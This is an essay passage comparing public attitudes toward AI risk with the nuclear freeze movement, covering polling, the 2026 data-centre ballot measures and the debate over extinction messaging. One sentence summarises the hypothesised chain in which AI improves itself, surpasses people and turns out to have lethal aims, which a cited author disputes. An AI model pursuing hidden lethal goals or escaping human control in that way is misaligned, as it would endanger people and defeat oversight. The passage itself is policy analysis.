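Many people use AI at work or at home, which was never true of nuclear weapons. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27 percent expected a negative one. According to protection motivation theory, people are less likely to act on a warning if doing so means giving up something they value. The steady support for the nuclear freeze is therefore a weaker guide to opinion on AI, because a freeze would have taken nothing away from most voters.

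Familiarity with AI does not always make people more favourable towards it, though. According to Pew, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, even as they encountered it more in education and at work. They had previously been the most optimistic age group.

### From worry to votes

In the studies of nuclear activism, people were more likely to act when they thought a particular action would reduce the threat. There is little comparable evidence on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the film *The Terminator* and then told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One man's remark doesn't show how common this feeling is. In the Politico survey, 17 percent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That response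 resembles the despair of some high-school seniors in 1982, but it doesn't show whether the respondents thought anyone could prevent the destruction.

People did act on a more local issue, the large data centres that AI depends on. In the elections of November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The nuclear freeze had also won almost everywhere it was on the ballot, but many of those votes were only symbolic, whereas the data-centre measures included an outright ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

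Fear of extinction was probably not the main reason. When the survey researchers who wrote that article asked Americans in August why they opposed data centres, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to data centres rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. That is more than chance would explain if both polls had the same margin of error, but electricity bills and campaign advertising could have caused the rise as easily as the warnings.

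Campaigners seem to have understood this. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of the election, says the groups that favoured regulation succeeded because they turned an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety and data centres. Those groups also outspent the industry's supporters, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, so the message was not their only advantage.

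National policy had moved less. On 29 September, Trump announced an agreement with AI companies that relied on self-regulation, while 86 percent of Americans wanted to require independent safety standards. As with the freeze, support from a very large majority was not enough to make the president adopt the policy.

### The argument over extinction messaging

Those who favour extinction warnings argue that a very large harm deserves attention even if it is improbable, as the title of *Big bang, low bar* suggests. The article replies to an editorial in *Nature* that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked people to discuss the actual risks of AI instead. Supporters also argue that the public can worry about extinction and other AI risks at the same time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the headline experiment to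 argue that people who worry about one danger from AI do not usually worry less about another. The experiment supports this for individual readers.

Some opponents think the warnings are wrong. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes the chain of reasoning behind the two prominent warnings of 2025, in which AI rapidly improves itself, far surpasses people and then turns out to have lethal aims. If he is right, spreading the warnings would be a mistake even if they persuaded everyone.

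Others object that the warnings do not work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the threat to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and report that this approach did better in message tests.

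The nuclear record supports only part of their case. The suggestion that people avoid thinking about death resembles Robert Jay Lifton's theory of numbing, for which the evidence was weak. The claim that extinction feels remote fits much better with Susan Fiske's finding that nuclear war had low salience, and with the 25 percent of voters who expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue. The freeze campaign is a partial counterexample, since it mobilised many people around a threat to everyone, but it gave them a petition to sign and a measure to vote for.

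Support for regulation may also depend less on fear than on what people think of existing policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data from the European Union, found that people's judgement of whether current rules were adequate was one of the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. The data are correlational, but they suggest that a warning would be more persuasive if it also explained what current rules fail to cover.

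A fair test would randomly assign people to a message about extinction or jobs, with or without a specific proposal, and count how many wrote to their representatives in the next month. If including a proposal made more difference than the choice of danger, the two camps would have less reason to argue about which danger to emphasize.
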